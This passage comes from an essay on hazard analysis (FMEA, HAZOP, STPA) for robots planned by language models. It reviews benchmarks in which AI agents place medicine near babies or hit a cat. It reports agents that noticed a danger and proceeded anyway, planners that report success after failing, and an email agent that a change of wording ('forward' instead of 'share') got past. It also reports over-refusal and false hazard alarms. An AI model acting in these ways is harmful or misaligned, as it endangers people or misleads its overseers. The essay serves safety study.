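Much stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages are out of date. The division into stages is still useful, although the stages are functions of the planner and not separate parts. A single model may perform all four in one response, leaving an analyst no intermediate output to inspect. The tests also cannot always show which stage failed. For example, a model that agrees to pour hot water near the dog may have understood the request but not refused it. This matters for FMEA because a model that misunderstands a request needs a different remedy from one that understands it and complies.

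Each stage can have several failure modes. *Guardian* (2025) creates training examples for a failure detector by damaging correct plans in five ways: changing the object, changing the target, swapping steps, deleting a step or inserting an extra one. These correspond closely to the HAZOP guide words "other than", "before", "no" and "as well as", so an analyst who has already done a HAZOP of some typical plans has most of the FMEA rows for plan generation.

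The four stages don't include memory. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) uses FMEA as the basis for seven categories of failure in language-model agents. In the three that arise mainly in long tasks, the agent loses early information because its context is full, overlooks a rule that is still in the context, or keeps building on an early mistake. For example, someone might tell a workshop robot in the morning to leave workstation 3 alone, and by the afternoon the planner may no longer take that instruction into account. Memory therefore deserves its own rows for any robot that works through a shift without a restart.

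### A robot that moves part boxes

Guiochet's SAPHARI robot, the mobile arm that carries boxes of parts, is a good industrial example because workers share its space and can push the arm by hand when it gets stuck. Suppose a language model plans for a robot like this, and a worker asks the robot to bring a box of steel brackets from the shelf.

*Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) reports hazards from a HAZOP-UML study of a similar machine. In one, the software calculates a path for the arm without keeping the box level, and parts fall on a person. The paper also derives a rule that the arm must not extend beyond the base while the base is moving. The table below has FMEA rows for these two hazards and four invented ones. All scores are illustrative and run from 1 to 10.

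| Component | Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on people | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | The grip is too weak | The box slips as the arm lifts it | Brackets fall on a worker's foot | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 |
| Carry | The arm stays extended while the base drives | The box sticks out into the aisle | The arm hits a worker in passing | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
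| Task understanding | The planner picks the wrong "other box" | A much heavier box arrives | A worker strains their back lifting it | 4 | 5 | 7 | 140 |
| Perception of the scene | The planner misses a worker kneeling at the shelf | The robot drives right up to the shelf | The robot pins the worker against it | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Plan generation | The plan leaves out removing the old box | The new box lands on top of it and tips | The box falls on a worker's hands | 6 | 4 | 4 | 96 |
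| Low-level action | The call does not require a level box | The box tilts on the way | Brackets fall on a worker | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |

A high detection score means that the existing safeguards are unlikely to detect the failure in time. The planner's own report should do little to lower this score, because planners sometimes report success after failing.

The column for effects on people is the hardest to fill in. An engineer who knows the gripper can predict that a box will slip, but whether it lands on someone's foot depends on where people are standing. The severity and occurrence scores therefore depend on assumptions about the workshop as well as the robot.

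### The risk priority number

The last column is the *risk priority number*, the product of the three scores. Teams have traditionally worked down the list from the highest number. Here, they would deal with the weak grip (5 × 6 × 6 = 180) before the extended arm (9 × 3 × 6 = 162), although the weak grip bruises a foot and the extended arm could cause a serious head injury.

The scores do not contain enough information to tell whether frequent minor injuries add up to more harm than a rare serious one, so they cannot justify this order on those grounds. They are *ordinal*, which means they rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. Severity 9 is worse than severity 5, but not necessarily 1.8 times as bad. A team could relabel level 9 as 20 and level 10 as 25 without changing the order of the levels. The extended arm would then score 20 × 3 × 6 = 360, twice as much as the weak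 grip, even though the team had learned nothing new about the robot.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the result "nonsense squared" because calculating it takes two multiplications, and the scores cannot meaningfully be multiplied even once. He also notes that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products. For instance, a hazardous fault in a car and a flaw in its fit and finish can both score 360. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that the number is more sensitive to some small changes than to others. Experts' scores often differ by one point, and if one engineer gives the extended arm a detection score of 7 instead of 6, its product rises to 189 and it overtakes the weak grip.

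Wheeler proposes scoring each of the three from 1 to 5 and writing the digits side by side, severity first, instead of multiplying them. If the team halves its scores and rounds up, the extended arm becomes 523 and the weak grip 333, so the arm comes first. A reader of his article objected that this can mislead too, since on a ten-point scale 811 would outrank 799. The 811 failure is only slightly more severe, and is very rare and easy to detect.

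The risk priority number was standard in the car industry, which has since replaced it. A joint handbook from the American industry body AIAG and its German counterpart VDA (2019) uses *action priority* instead. A single table assigns each of the 1,000 combinations of ratings a high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another widely used FMEA standard, added the method in its latest revision.

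*Data-Driven Process FMEA for Flexible Manufacturing Systems* (2026) applies a simplified version to an assembly line. A failure gets high priority if its severity is 9 or 10, regardless of its other scores, or if its severity is at least 7 and its occurrence and detection are both at least 6. Under these rules the extended arm and the kneeling worker are high priority and the weak grip is medium. The rules also give medium priority to a severity of 5 or 6 with "elevated" occurrence or detection, but they do not define "elevated", so the priorities in the last two rows of the part-box table are a matter of judgement. The handbook's full table weighs all three scores even for the most severe failures, so it may rank some of them lower.

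A severity-first rule is also practical for a robot near people, because severity is the score a team can estimate best. People know roughly how badly a heavy arm can injure someone's head, but an occurrence score for a language model's errors is much harder to justify.

### Where an occurrence score could come from

On a production line, engineers can base occurrence scores on failure records. The assembly-line study divides the number of times a failure happened by the number of cycles in which it could have happened. Over four weeks, the line recorded 186 failures of all kinds in 2,743 cycles. The system that moves pallets between stations earned an occurrence score of 6. According to the study, engineers relying on general judgement would probably have given it 3 or 4. No second team scored the line without the data, so this comparison is hypothetical, but it is plausible that people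 underestimate small, routine stoppages.

The same calculation works for a robot's skills. If the gripper drops 12 boxes in 1,000 lifts, its failure rate is 1.2%, and that rate should stay roughly the same next month if the boxes and the gripper don't change. But a new robot has no such history. *Assessment of Failures in Collaborative Human-Robot Assembly Workcells* notes that experts on human–robot work are often unlikely to agree on their scores, because historical records barely exist.

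A planner's error rate is less stable because it depends on the scene and the wording. SafeMind's perception tests paired the same harmless instruction with a safe image and a dangerous one. GPT-4o completed 97.7% of the tasks with safe images but avoided harm in only 19.1% of those with dangerous images. Wording changed the behavior of an email agent that Wang and colleagues describe. It refused to "share" messages containing sensitive data but agreed to "forward" them.

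A single occurrence score therefore depends on an assumed mix of instructions and scenes. Suppose a planner acts unsafely in 81% of dangerous scenes, as GPT-4o did. If one instruction in 1,000 involves such a scene, the planner will act unsafely about 0.8 times per 1,000 instructions. In a crowded workshop where one in 20 does, the figure is about 40. The same model's failure rate is then 50 times higher, enough to raise its score several steps on most occurrence scales. A benchmark can estimate the 81%, but estimating how often instructions involve dangerous scenes requires records from the workshop.

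The software around the model also changes the rate. In SafeMind's tests, GPT-4o's safety rate on the ordering tasks ranged from 15.1% to 67.3% across five existing agent designs, compared with 61.1% for the model alone. The lowest figure came from a design that splits a task into subgoals and plans each one separately, which makes it easy to lose the order between them. *SPIN* (2026) found a smaller effect on industrial planning tasks, where its full system averaged 1.48 types of failure per task and the baseline 1.87. An occurrence score for a planner is therefore valid only for the model and software it was measured with, and a team would have to measure it again after every update.

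Some researchers don't use the score. Guiochet says information about likelihood is usually too complex or impossible to obtain, so he rates only severity in his worksheets. *Failing Gracefully* assumes that the robot will fail at some point and evaluates what would happen if it failed now. For each person or object nearby, the method multiplies the probability that the failure would affect them by the severity of that contact. The motion planner then looks for a path that keeps the total low without a long detour.

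The method estimates that probability from the area where the carried object and the person overlap, as seen from above. It divides this area by the area of the object and by the area of the person, and takes the larger result. For example, if a box with an area of 0.24 square metres overlaps a worker who takes up 0.15 square metres, and the overlap is 0.06 square metres, the ratios are 0.25 and 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4. If the robot moves the box sideways until the overlap disappears, the estimate falls to zero.

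This measure is crude, because a falling box can bounce or tip sideways, and someone still has to choose a number for severity. It does help the robot decide where to hold the box, even when the gripper's failure rate is unknown. It helps less with the planner's own failures, because if the model misses the kneeling worker, the calculation won't include that worker's position.

### Causing failures on purpose

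Engineers can also learn about failures through *fault injection*, which means deliberately breaking one part of a system and watching what follows. They can use it to test an FMEA table's entries on effects and detection, but it cannot show how often a part will fail in normal use.

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, did this with a simulated arm that picks up a red block and places it in a marked zone. Llama-3, an open model from 2024, planned the movements in one set of runs, and a conventional program given the correct steps in advance planned them in the other. Each planner had 75 runs, in matched pairs with the same starting positions, fault and random numbers.

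| Injected fault | Scripted planner succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Out-of-date position data | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Target moved out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Out-of-date data and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Damaged plan text | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | **48 of 75 (64%)** | **33 of 75 (44%)** |

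Without the damaged plans, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60 runs (55%), and they succeeded and failed in the same pairs. The entire gap comes from the last fault, which deleted required fields from the language model's plan or broke its syntax. The language model writes its plan in JSON, a structured text format, and software checks the text before the arm moves. The scripted planner passes its steps directly within the program, so this fault could not affect it.

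The comparison therefore tests the interface that turns the model's text into commands, not how well the model plans. With one block and one zone there is essentially one sensible plan, and once both planners had produced it, the outcome depended only on physics. Joy acknowledges that the study does not test plans with valid syntax but the wrong meaning, and most of the planner rows in the part-box table are failures of that kind.

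The damaged plans are the reassuring cases for a hazard analysis, because the checker rejected them, the arm stayed still and the safety monitor recorded no incidents. This failure would have low severity and detection scores in an FMEA table, at least for a robot that has not yet picked anything up. A robot holding a heavy box over a workstation cannot safely just stop when it receives a damaged plan.

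The planners also differed in safety, even though their success rates matched. When Joy moved the target out of reach, both planners failed every time, but the scripted planner caused safety incidents only at the largest offset, while the language model caused them at all three offsets. An incident meant a violent collision or a block leaving the permitted area. Joy set the force threshold for a collision at 3,000 newtons, just above the forces of a normal grasp in the simulator, so it doesn't measure what would injure a person.

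The study is small, with five runs for each planner at most settings. According to Joy's formula, the mildest version of the text fault should damage about 46% of plans, yet all five of the language model's runs at that setting failed. Five runs are too few to tell whether that was bad luck or a stronger fault than Joy intended.

### Failures in combination

FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it can miss combinations of failures in a robot just as it can in a chemical plant. Suppose the part-box robot uses a sensor to measure its grip and puts the box down if the grip weakens. A weak grip alone is then tolerable, and so is a sensor that drifts and reads too high while the grip is strong. If both happen together, the robot doesn't detect the weak grip, and the box falls without warning.

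Failures can also share a cause. On the assembly line in the data-driven study, unsteady air pressure changes how far the pneumatic cylinders travel, which makes the position sensors less reliable. The resulting misalignment can damage a bolt's thread several steps later. An FMEA table could list these as separate pneumatic, sensor and fastening problems. Failures in language-model agents can be linked in the same way. Wang and colleagues allow a failed run to belong to several of their categories because an agent that forgets a rule may then make a false assumption and build on it.

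FMEA also assumes that someone can list the failures in advance. A presentation at MIT PSAS (2026), a workshop on system safety, argues that this assumption does not hold for large fleets of AI robots, nor does the assumption that designers specify all behaviour beforehand. This seems too pessimistic for the skills of a single robot. A gripper can fail in a limited number of ways, and the list in *Failing Gracefully* covers a good share of them. An analyst could work through a library of a dozen skills once and reuse the results for years, provided the hardware stays the same. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different gripper or mobile base changes how a robot makes contact with objects and recovers from errors, so a robot with a new body needs a new analysis.

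Plans are harder to review than individual skills. A robot with three skills, five boxes and four places can move to any place, grasp any box and put any box in any place, which makes 4 + 5 + 20 = 29 possible calls. Those calls form more than 20 million different five-step sequences. Most are pointless, such as those that place a box before picking it up, but the rest are still too many to review in advance, and some of them will hurt people even though every skill works.

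Longer plans also have more steps where a small error can occur. If each call succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, a five-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time and a 20-step plan about 67%. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025 on simulated robot tasks and found that performance fell steeply after only a few subtasks were added.

The entries "the grip is too weak" and "the box slips" apply to every plan that calls the grasp skill, so software could look them up whenever a new plan arrives. The severity score, however, also depends on the plan and the scene, which determine what the robot is lifting and whether anyone is at risk. Dropping a box of foam inserts might deserve a 2, while dropping a box of steel brackets might deserve an 8 if someone is working underneath.

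## Hazards in a plan that is carried out exactly as written

Suppose the girl waiting for her soup has a two-year-old brother, who is playing on her bedroom floor. The robot picks up the right bowl, checks that she is awake, keeps the bowl level, sets it down in the middle of the bedside table, where she can reach it, and tells her it is there. Her brother then pulls himself up on the edge of the table and reaches for the bowl.

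FMEA has no row for this accident because every skill worked. HAZOP does little better, because its guide words prompt analysts to look for departures from the design intent, and the robot did not depart from it. Of the 114 deviations in the soup plan, one comes close to identifying the hazard. An analyst who applies "as well as" to the condition that the bowl ends up within the daughter's reach might ask who else can reach it. But, as with the wet floor in the hall, they would have to think of the brother themselves. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) make a similar criticism about mobile robots in general, that conventional methods do not help analysts find a robot's encounters with things unrelated to its mission.

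HAZOP and FMEA are based on the assumption that a system is safe as long as it does what its designers specified. That assumption is reasonable for a refinery, but not for a plan that a language model wrote a few seconds ago. Kirwan's guide word "wrong action" partly covers flaws in the plan itself, but it comes with no criteria for deciding whether an action is wrong.

### Starting from the losses

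System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent, so it doesn't need a safe plan to compare against. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) motivate the method with accidents in which no component failed. In one, rental cars could not drive off the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferries had moved the cars that way. The soup accident also happened without a component failure, with a working robot, a sturdy table and a curious child.

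The analyst first lists the losses, such as "a person suffers a scald", and then the system states that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas call such a state a hazard, but it is closer to what ISO 12100 calls a hazardous situation. For the soup robot, one hazardous situation is "hot liquid is within reach of someone who cannot handle it safely".

Under the handbook's rules, "the robot is carrying hot soup" would not qualify as one of these states, because the robot can't deliver soup without carrying it, just as an aircraft can't do its job without being in the air. The designers must also have some control over the state, so it can concern where the robot leaves hot soup but not where a toddler crawls. The analyst then reverses the statement to get a constraint: hot liquid must stay out of reach of anyone who cannot handle it safely. Because this constraint isn't limited to a particular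 bowl, bedroom or brother, it also applies to plans that nobody has written yet.

In the second step, the analyst draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. In the soup example, the parent instructs the planner, the planner calls the skills, and the skills move the arm. The scene description and the skills' success messages travel in the other direction. In the third step, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*, commands that could lead to a hazardous situation. In the fourth, the analyst works out why a controller might give such a command, or why a safe command might not have the right effect.

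### One command and four ways for it to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is unsafe only in a particular context, according to the handbook definition used in *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four kinds of unsafe control action. Here they are for the fourth step of the soup plan, place(bowl, table).

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example in the girl's bedroom |
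|---|---|
| The planner does not give the command | The robot stands by the bed holding hot soup, and the girl reaches up for it |
| The planner gives the command | The robot puts the bowl on the table while her brother can reach it |
| The planner gives the command too early, too late or out of order | The robot puts the bowl down before a parent has come in to watch the boy |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The gripper opens before the bowl rests on the table, or keeps hold of it after the girl starts to lift it |

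Most of these closely resemble guide words, such as "no", "early", "late" and "part of". The second row covers "exactly as intended", which has no matching guide word. To fill in that row, the analyst has to find a situation in which the correct command is dangerous, which is how the analysis comes to include the brother. The last row matters less for a planner than for a skill, because calling `place` is a single event and the software inside the skill decides when the gripper opens.

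The five calls in the soup plan and the four kinds of unsafe control action give 20 questions, compared with 90 deviations for the same calls in HAZOP-UML. However, each question can have many answers, depending on the context. For example, three facts might matter when the robot places the bowl: whether the soup is hot, whether the boy is in the room and whether an adult is watching him. These give eight possible contexts, and the command is clearly unsafe in only one of them. Ten such facts would give 1,024 contexts.

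Senczyszyn and colleagues applied STPA to a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. Its neural network turns sensor readings directly into motion, so there are no separate commands to list, and there are too many combinations of state and action to check one by one. So they divided the flight into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and looked for unsafe behaviour in each. A planner that calls named skills is easier to analyse, because each call is already a separate command.

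Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, and took much less time and money. Leveson developed STPA, so this claim needs some caution. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) also favour STPA, but in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* they describe it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Both accounts could be right if STPA takes little work by the standards of aircraft design, but it would still be far too slow to apply by hand to every robot plan for an everyday task.

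### The context and feedback that a plan leaves out

A plan is a list of commands, but an STPA analysis also requires knowing what the controller believes when it gives them. These beliefs are the controller's *process model*. Thomas (2018) writes in *STPA intro* that the model includes the current state of the system, the ways that state can change and the relationships that should hold between the system's variables. The controller updates the model from feedback. Thomas (2013) points out in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often happen when the model is wrong.

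Leveson and Thomas retell the well-known case of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to report touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded, which was expected, but the software's requirements did not include this. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

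The soup robot's information could similarly fail to match the room. Its planner relies on a scene description, which may leave out the brother because he came in a minute later. After the robot puts the bowl down, the Place skill correctly reports success, but the report doesn't include who can reach the table. An analyst therefore needs the scene description and a list of what the robot senses after each step, neither of which is part of the plan. In the system that Shaji and colleagues built, the Look-Around skill could supply some of the missing information if the planner called it at the right moment and the skill reported people as well as objects.

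A safe plan can also become dangerous when the robot recovers from a minor failure. Suppose the planner accounts for the boy and chooses a high shelf. If the shelf is full, the Place skill reports a failure and the planner switches to the nearest free surface, which is the bedside table.

Guiochet objects that STPA does not model scenarios of use, which is a fair criticism for a robot in a bedroom. A control structure shows that the planner can command the arm, but not when the girl takes the bowl or when her brother arrives. A HAZOP-UML sequence diagram can include both events. The two methods could be used together, with STPA supplying the constraint on hot liquids and a sequence diagram showing when the robot could violate it.

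### How often robots and planners do this

Researchers have built several tests in which an ordinary household request becomes dangerous because of the scene. The one closest to the soup plan comes from *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026). It has 91 simulated tabletop scenes in which a robot arm cannot complete the instruction without creating a danger. One instruction is to close a microwave while a cat sits in the door's path. The researchers tested twelve *vision-language agents*, general-purpose models that receive camera images and either choose a motion from a short list or refuse. They also tested eight *vision-language-action policies*, which turn the images and the instruction directly into arm movements.

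*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a written description of a house and asked for a complete plan. Its 243 tasks, such as boiling a potato, contain an average of 12 potential hazards each, and every task has a safe plan. In *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the hazard is already present when the robot arrives. For example, a phone is in the sink where the robot has to wash a knife, and the model should remove the phone first. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier benchmark, EmbodyGuard, with 942 scenarios. About 400 are harmless requests that need a precaution, such as unwrapping a sandwich before toasting it, and the rest are openly malicious.

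| Benchmark | Models | What counts as unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, November 2026 | 12 agents, 8 policies | The robot brings about the dangerous state | 37.4% of the agents' attempts |
| Farag and colleagues, October 2026 | 9 | Any hazard occurs during the plan or remains after it | 63% of the safest capable model's plans without safety advice, 15% with it |
| Torres-Fonseca and colleagues, April 2026 | 11 | The model does not remove the existing hazard | 40% of cases for the best model |
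| Son and colleagues, 2025 | 13 | The plan omits the precaution or fails for another reason | 55% of plans for the best model |

These rates measure different things. Son and colleagues' best model was OpenAI's o1, and errors in the formal language that the plans had to use accounted for 12 points of its 55% rate. Software can't carry out a plan it can't read, so at most 43% of o1's plans were dangerous. Farag and colleagues count a dirty plate or an open cupboard as a hazard, as they do metal in a microwave, so one untidy detail is enough for a plan to count as unsafe. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues mark a model down for failing to deal with a danger it did not create. They also gave each model the correct history of actions at every step, which makes the task easier than controlling a robot from start to finish.

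Of the studies in this section, Chang and colleagues' measures the problem most directly and tests the most recent models. Two of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, refused 72.2% of the time because they detected the danger, but still caused harm in 26.0% and 23.8% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 39.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest rate, at 69.6%. Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 2.9% of attempts, but it also completed just 8.3% of the 12 harmless control tasks, so its low rate may partly reflect a general failure to complete tasks.

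"Harm" here means that the simulated objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The simulator has no fire or heat, so the researchers counted what ISO calls hazardous situations.

The agents did worst when only the image showed the danger. If the original instruction was an ordinary request such as "turn on the stove", they caused harm in 49.7% of attempts, compared with 25.2% when the words alone made the danger clear.

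The agents also did badly when the danger came some time after the action. In 25 scenes, the instruction was to put medicine or a cleaning product next to food or toys, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The agents refused only 6.7% of these requests and caused harm in 61.1% of attempts. These scenes account for about 45% of all the harm the agents caused, and for 56 of the 71 harmful attempts by Claude Fable 5.2, which caused no harm in the scenes where something hot could touch a person or an animal.

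I think the soup plan has more in common with the medicine scenes than with other plans involving hot objects, so even the best agents may not handle it well. The robot leaves the hot bowl within reach without touching anyone with it, and has finished its task by the time the boy gets hurt. SafeGate's category of consequential hazards is meant to cover delayed effects like this.

Chang and colleagues counted staying still as a refusal, since vision-language-action policies have no other way to decline, and only one of the eight policies ever did so. Most caused little harm because they could rarely do the tasks. When the researchers trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations of similar actions, its completion rate on the control tasks rose from 19.4% to 38.9%, and its rate of harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. These policies are also hard to audit with guide words or STPA, because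 they output a stream of arm movements with no named steps to examine.

### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

Most of the agents could identify the danger when asked. Chang and colleagues showed them the same images and instructions and asked whether following them would pose a safety risk. Ten of the twelve answered yes for more than 87% of the dangerous instructions. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, did so for 95.6% but caused harm in 63.4% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that closing the microwave near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

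The other recent benchmarks show the same gap between recognising hazards and acting safely. In the kitchens with existing hazards, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards when given a written description of the scene, but took the right corrective action in only 60.1% of cases. These figures come from just 100 examples. Among the openly available models, Qwen 3 VL-32B recognised 57.2% and corrected 19.7%, although it chose the right next action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard. In Farag and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of unsafe single actions, but only 37% of its full plans were free of hazards when the prompt gave no safety advice.

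Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured recognition. Chang and colleagues report risk judgments only for dangerous instructions, so a model that overreports danger will appear better at recognizing it than it is, and an agent that answered yes every time would score 100%. False alarms are common in other studies. Nearly all the models Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested reported hazards in more than half of the safe scenes, and Gemini 3 Pro wrongly called 22.7% of Farag and colleagues' safe actions unsafe.

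As with skills, small error rates add up over a long plan. Farag and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions. If it avoided each of a task's 12 hazards at that rate, and its errors were independent, about 0.918¹² = 36% of its plans would be free of hazards. The actual figure was 28% without safety advice and 51% with the most help, so repeated chances for error could explain most of the gap between how often it recognised unsafe actions and how often its plans were free of hazards. They can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's gap, because the same calculation gives 0.992¹² = 91%, and only 37% of its plans were free of hazards.

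Gemini 3 Pro got much closer to that figure, reaching 85%, when its prompt included examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and a request to review the plan for hazards. It evidently had most of the relevant knowledge but did not use it without prompting. The question "is this risky?" is also a prompt to think about safety, while Chang and colleagues' instructions to the agents controlling the arm did not mention safety.

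Other prompting methods had mixed results. Chang and colleagues told the agents that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, not dolls, which lowered the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Asking the agents to write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues used a second copy of the model as a safety judge that passed its warnings to the first. With this help, Qwen 3 VL-32B dealt with 71.1% of the hazards involving misused appliances, up from 0.7%, but its average over all six types of hazard rose only from 19.7% to 32.5%. Reviewing a plan can also make it less useful. In Farag and colleagues' tests, the review step cut GPT-5-mini's task completion rate from 80% to 61%.

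Chang and colleagues also sorted the 1,224 harmful attempts by what the agents wrote about their actions.

- In 48.7%, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard.
- In 26.2%, it mentioned one of them without noticing a danger, for example by using the baby as a landmark for where to put something.
- In 16.3%, it noticed a danger and went ahead anyway.
- In 8.7%, it got a fact wrong, for example by taking a lit stove to be off.

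The agents wrote these comments after choosing their actions, so the comments may not show what led to the choice. They are still informative about Claude Fable 5.2, which noticed a danger in 67.6% of its harmful attempts. In one attempt, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It guarded against bumping into the baby but overlooked the danger that the baby would pick up the medicine.

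### Which of these errors guide words would raise

An analyst who applied guide words only to the robot's steps would miss most of the harm in Chang and colleagues' scenes, because the agent usually put the right bottle in the right place, in the right order. The main exceptions are cases where the agent misread the request, which an analyst could find with the guide word "other than". These misreadings rose from 4.4% to 13.6% of harmful attempts when the researchers replaced object names with vague descriptions such as "the brown shape".

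An analyst can apply "no" only to steps that are in the plan, so it can't reveal a missing precaution, such as the "unwrap the sandwich" step that the faulty plan leaves out. Missing precautions were the most common error in Son and colleagues' tests and affected 34% of o1's plans. The errors that guide words can find from the listed steps were much rarer. None of o1's plans failed because of misordered or extra steps, and 4.25% failed because they used an object unsuitably.

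Guide words can reveal a missing step if someone has written the right conditions. Applying "no" to the condition "the sandwich is out of its wrapper before the toaster starts" immediately reveals that the plan never unwraps the sandwich. Conditions can also help find dangers that remain after the task. Gemini 3 Pro often left such dangers even after reviewing its plans, and they accounted for 62% of its unsafe tasks in Farag and colleagues' tests. A condition such as "the stove is off at the end" would cover one of them.

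For the medicine scenes, the condition would be "the medicine is out of the baby's reach". The guide word "no" then covers an agent that never checks this, whether it overlooked the baby or used the baby as a landmark. "Other than" covers an agent that misjudges the distance, and "part of" fits Claude Fable 5.2, which checked the arm's distance from the baby but not the bottle's. Guide words would identify nearly every error in these scenes with this condition and almost none without it.

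STPA can help find such conditions, because an analyst who starts from the loss "a child swallows medicine" will identify this one without seeing the plan. A better camera would probably help less, because the agents usually saw the baby but had no rule about what it must not be able to reach. In the scenes where a baby was the potential victim, they failed to mention either the baby or the hazard in only 14.9% of their harmful attempts.

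## What open-ended instructions do to the assumptions of hazard analysis

An analyst can write the condition "the medicine is out of the baby's reach" only after learning that the home contains medicine and a baby. For chemical plants, the US federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, published online in the eCFR, requires employers to gather such facts before the analysis starts. They must compile written information on the chemicals, the equipment and the safe limits for quantities such as temperature and flow. Analysts may then use HAZOP, FMEA or one of several other methods.

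HAZOP and FMEA work because a plant has a finite list of functions, a design that rarely changes, a stated intent for every part and a site the team can visit. They also rely on operators who are trained and mean no harm, and on enough time for a team to meet. All seven assumptions can fail when a parent talks to a robot in the kitchen.

### Functions and intentions that nobody wrote down

Engineers can show a refinery's functions on a flow diagram, but they can't list everything a household robot might be asked to do. If someone tells the robot to "build the kids a den", it might push chairs together, spread a blanket over them and hang one corner on a lamp, where the bulb could set it alight. The robot needs only familiar skills for this, but no designer listed den-building as a function, so nobody asked how it could go wrong. Chen and colleagues built ARGOS to deal with this problem. They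 criticise hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers look for the dangers of each function on a fixed list, because a robot that accepts any request has no such list.

One way to keep the list finite is to treat refusal as one of the system's functions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists the ability to reject dangerous instructions among the functions of SimLingo, a driving system that takes instructions in ordinary language. Analysts can then ask how that ability might fail in each driving situation, as they would for the brakes. This makes the analysis possible on paper, but a single row of the analysis now hides the hard question of which instructions are dangerous, and when.

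An instruction such as "tidy up" leaves part of the intent unstated. The intent of the ethylene oxide pipe was a substance, a direction and a rate, so an analyst could apply the guide words "more" and "reverse" to it. "Tidy up" doesn't settle whether the robot should move the tablets that someone left beside the kettle as a reminder, or the walking stick leaning against an armchair. If the planner decides to put the stick in the hall cupboard, an analyst will look for deviations from that step, such as leaving the stick where it was, even though leaving it there is safer than following the plan.

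The robot could ask the user for the missing facts, and *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* has its model record unknowns along with the hazards it finds. But few people would answer a dozen questions every time they wanted the robot to tidy up.

### Management of change

The American rule covers changes to a plant through a procedure called *management of change*. Before anyone alters the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating steps, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. The employer must also train the people whose work it affects before the process restarts. The Flixborough disaster of 1974 shows why this matters. Workers had replaced a leaking reactor with a temporary bypass pipe that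 nobody had properly designed, and the pipe burst.

Suppose someone asks a robot to water the plants. The watering can is missing, so the planner picks a jug from under the sink. In a process plant, this would be a change of equipment, and a reviewer would want to know what the jug last held. The robot carries on without that check, as the models did in Shaji and colleagues' simulated flat.

Under the American rule, a team must update and revalidate a plant's hazard analysis at least every five years. In that time, a robot that handles 30 requests a day and changes its plan during ten of them produces 73,000 new or altered plans, or 40 a day.

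The rule exempts a *replacement in kind*, meaning one that satisfies the design specification. For example, an identical valve can replace a worn one without a review. The same exemption would be very useful for robots, since most jugs are interchangeable, but nobody has written a specification for the plan. If the specification were "a container that has held only water", software could accept one jug and reject another without reopening the whole analysis.

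Management of change still suits the parts of a robot that change slowly. A manufacturer could review each new gripper, skill or version of the language model before releasing it. Only the plans and the rooms the robot works in change too often for this kind of review.

### An unfamiliar kitchen and an untrained operator

A plant's hazard analysis has to cover the facility's siting, and the employer controls which contractors enter the hazardous areas. A robot manufacturer knows far less about its customers' homes than an employer knows about its plant. "Put the kettle on" can mean pressing a switch in one kitchen and lighting a gas ring under a curtain in another.

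Even a good description of the room may not be detailed enough. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) introduces eleven laboratory and household tasks in which an ordinary instruction is dangerous because of something in the scene. Each has a harmless version with the same instruction. In one pair, the robot has to clear a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The robot should move a wooden spoon there, but if the object on the board is a knife, it should decline and tell a person.

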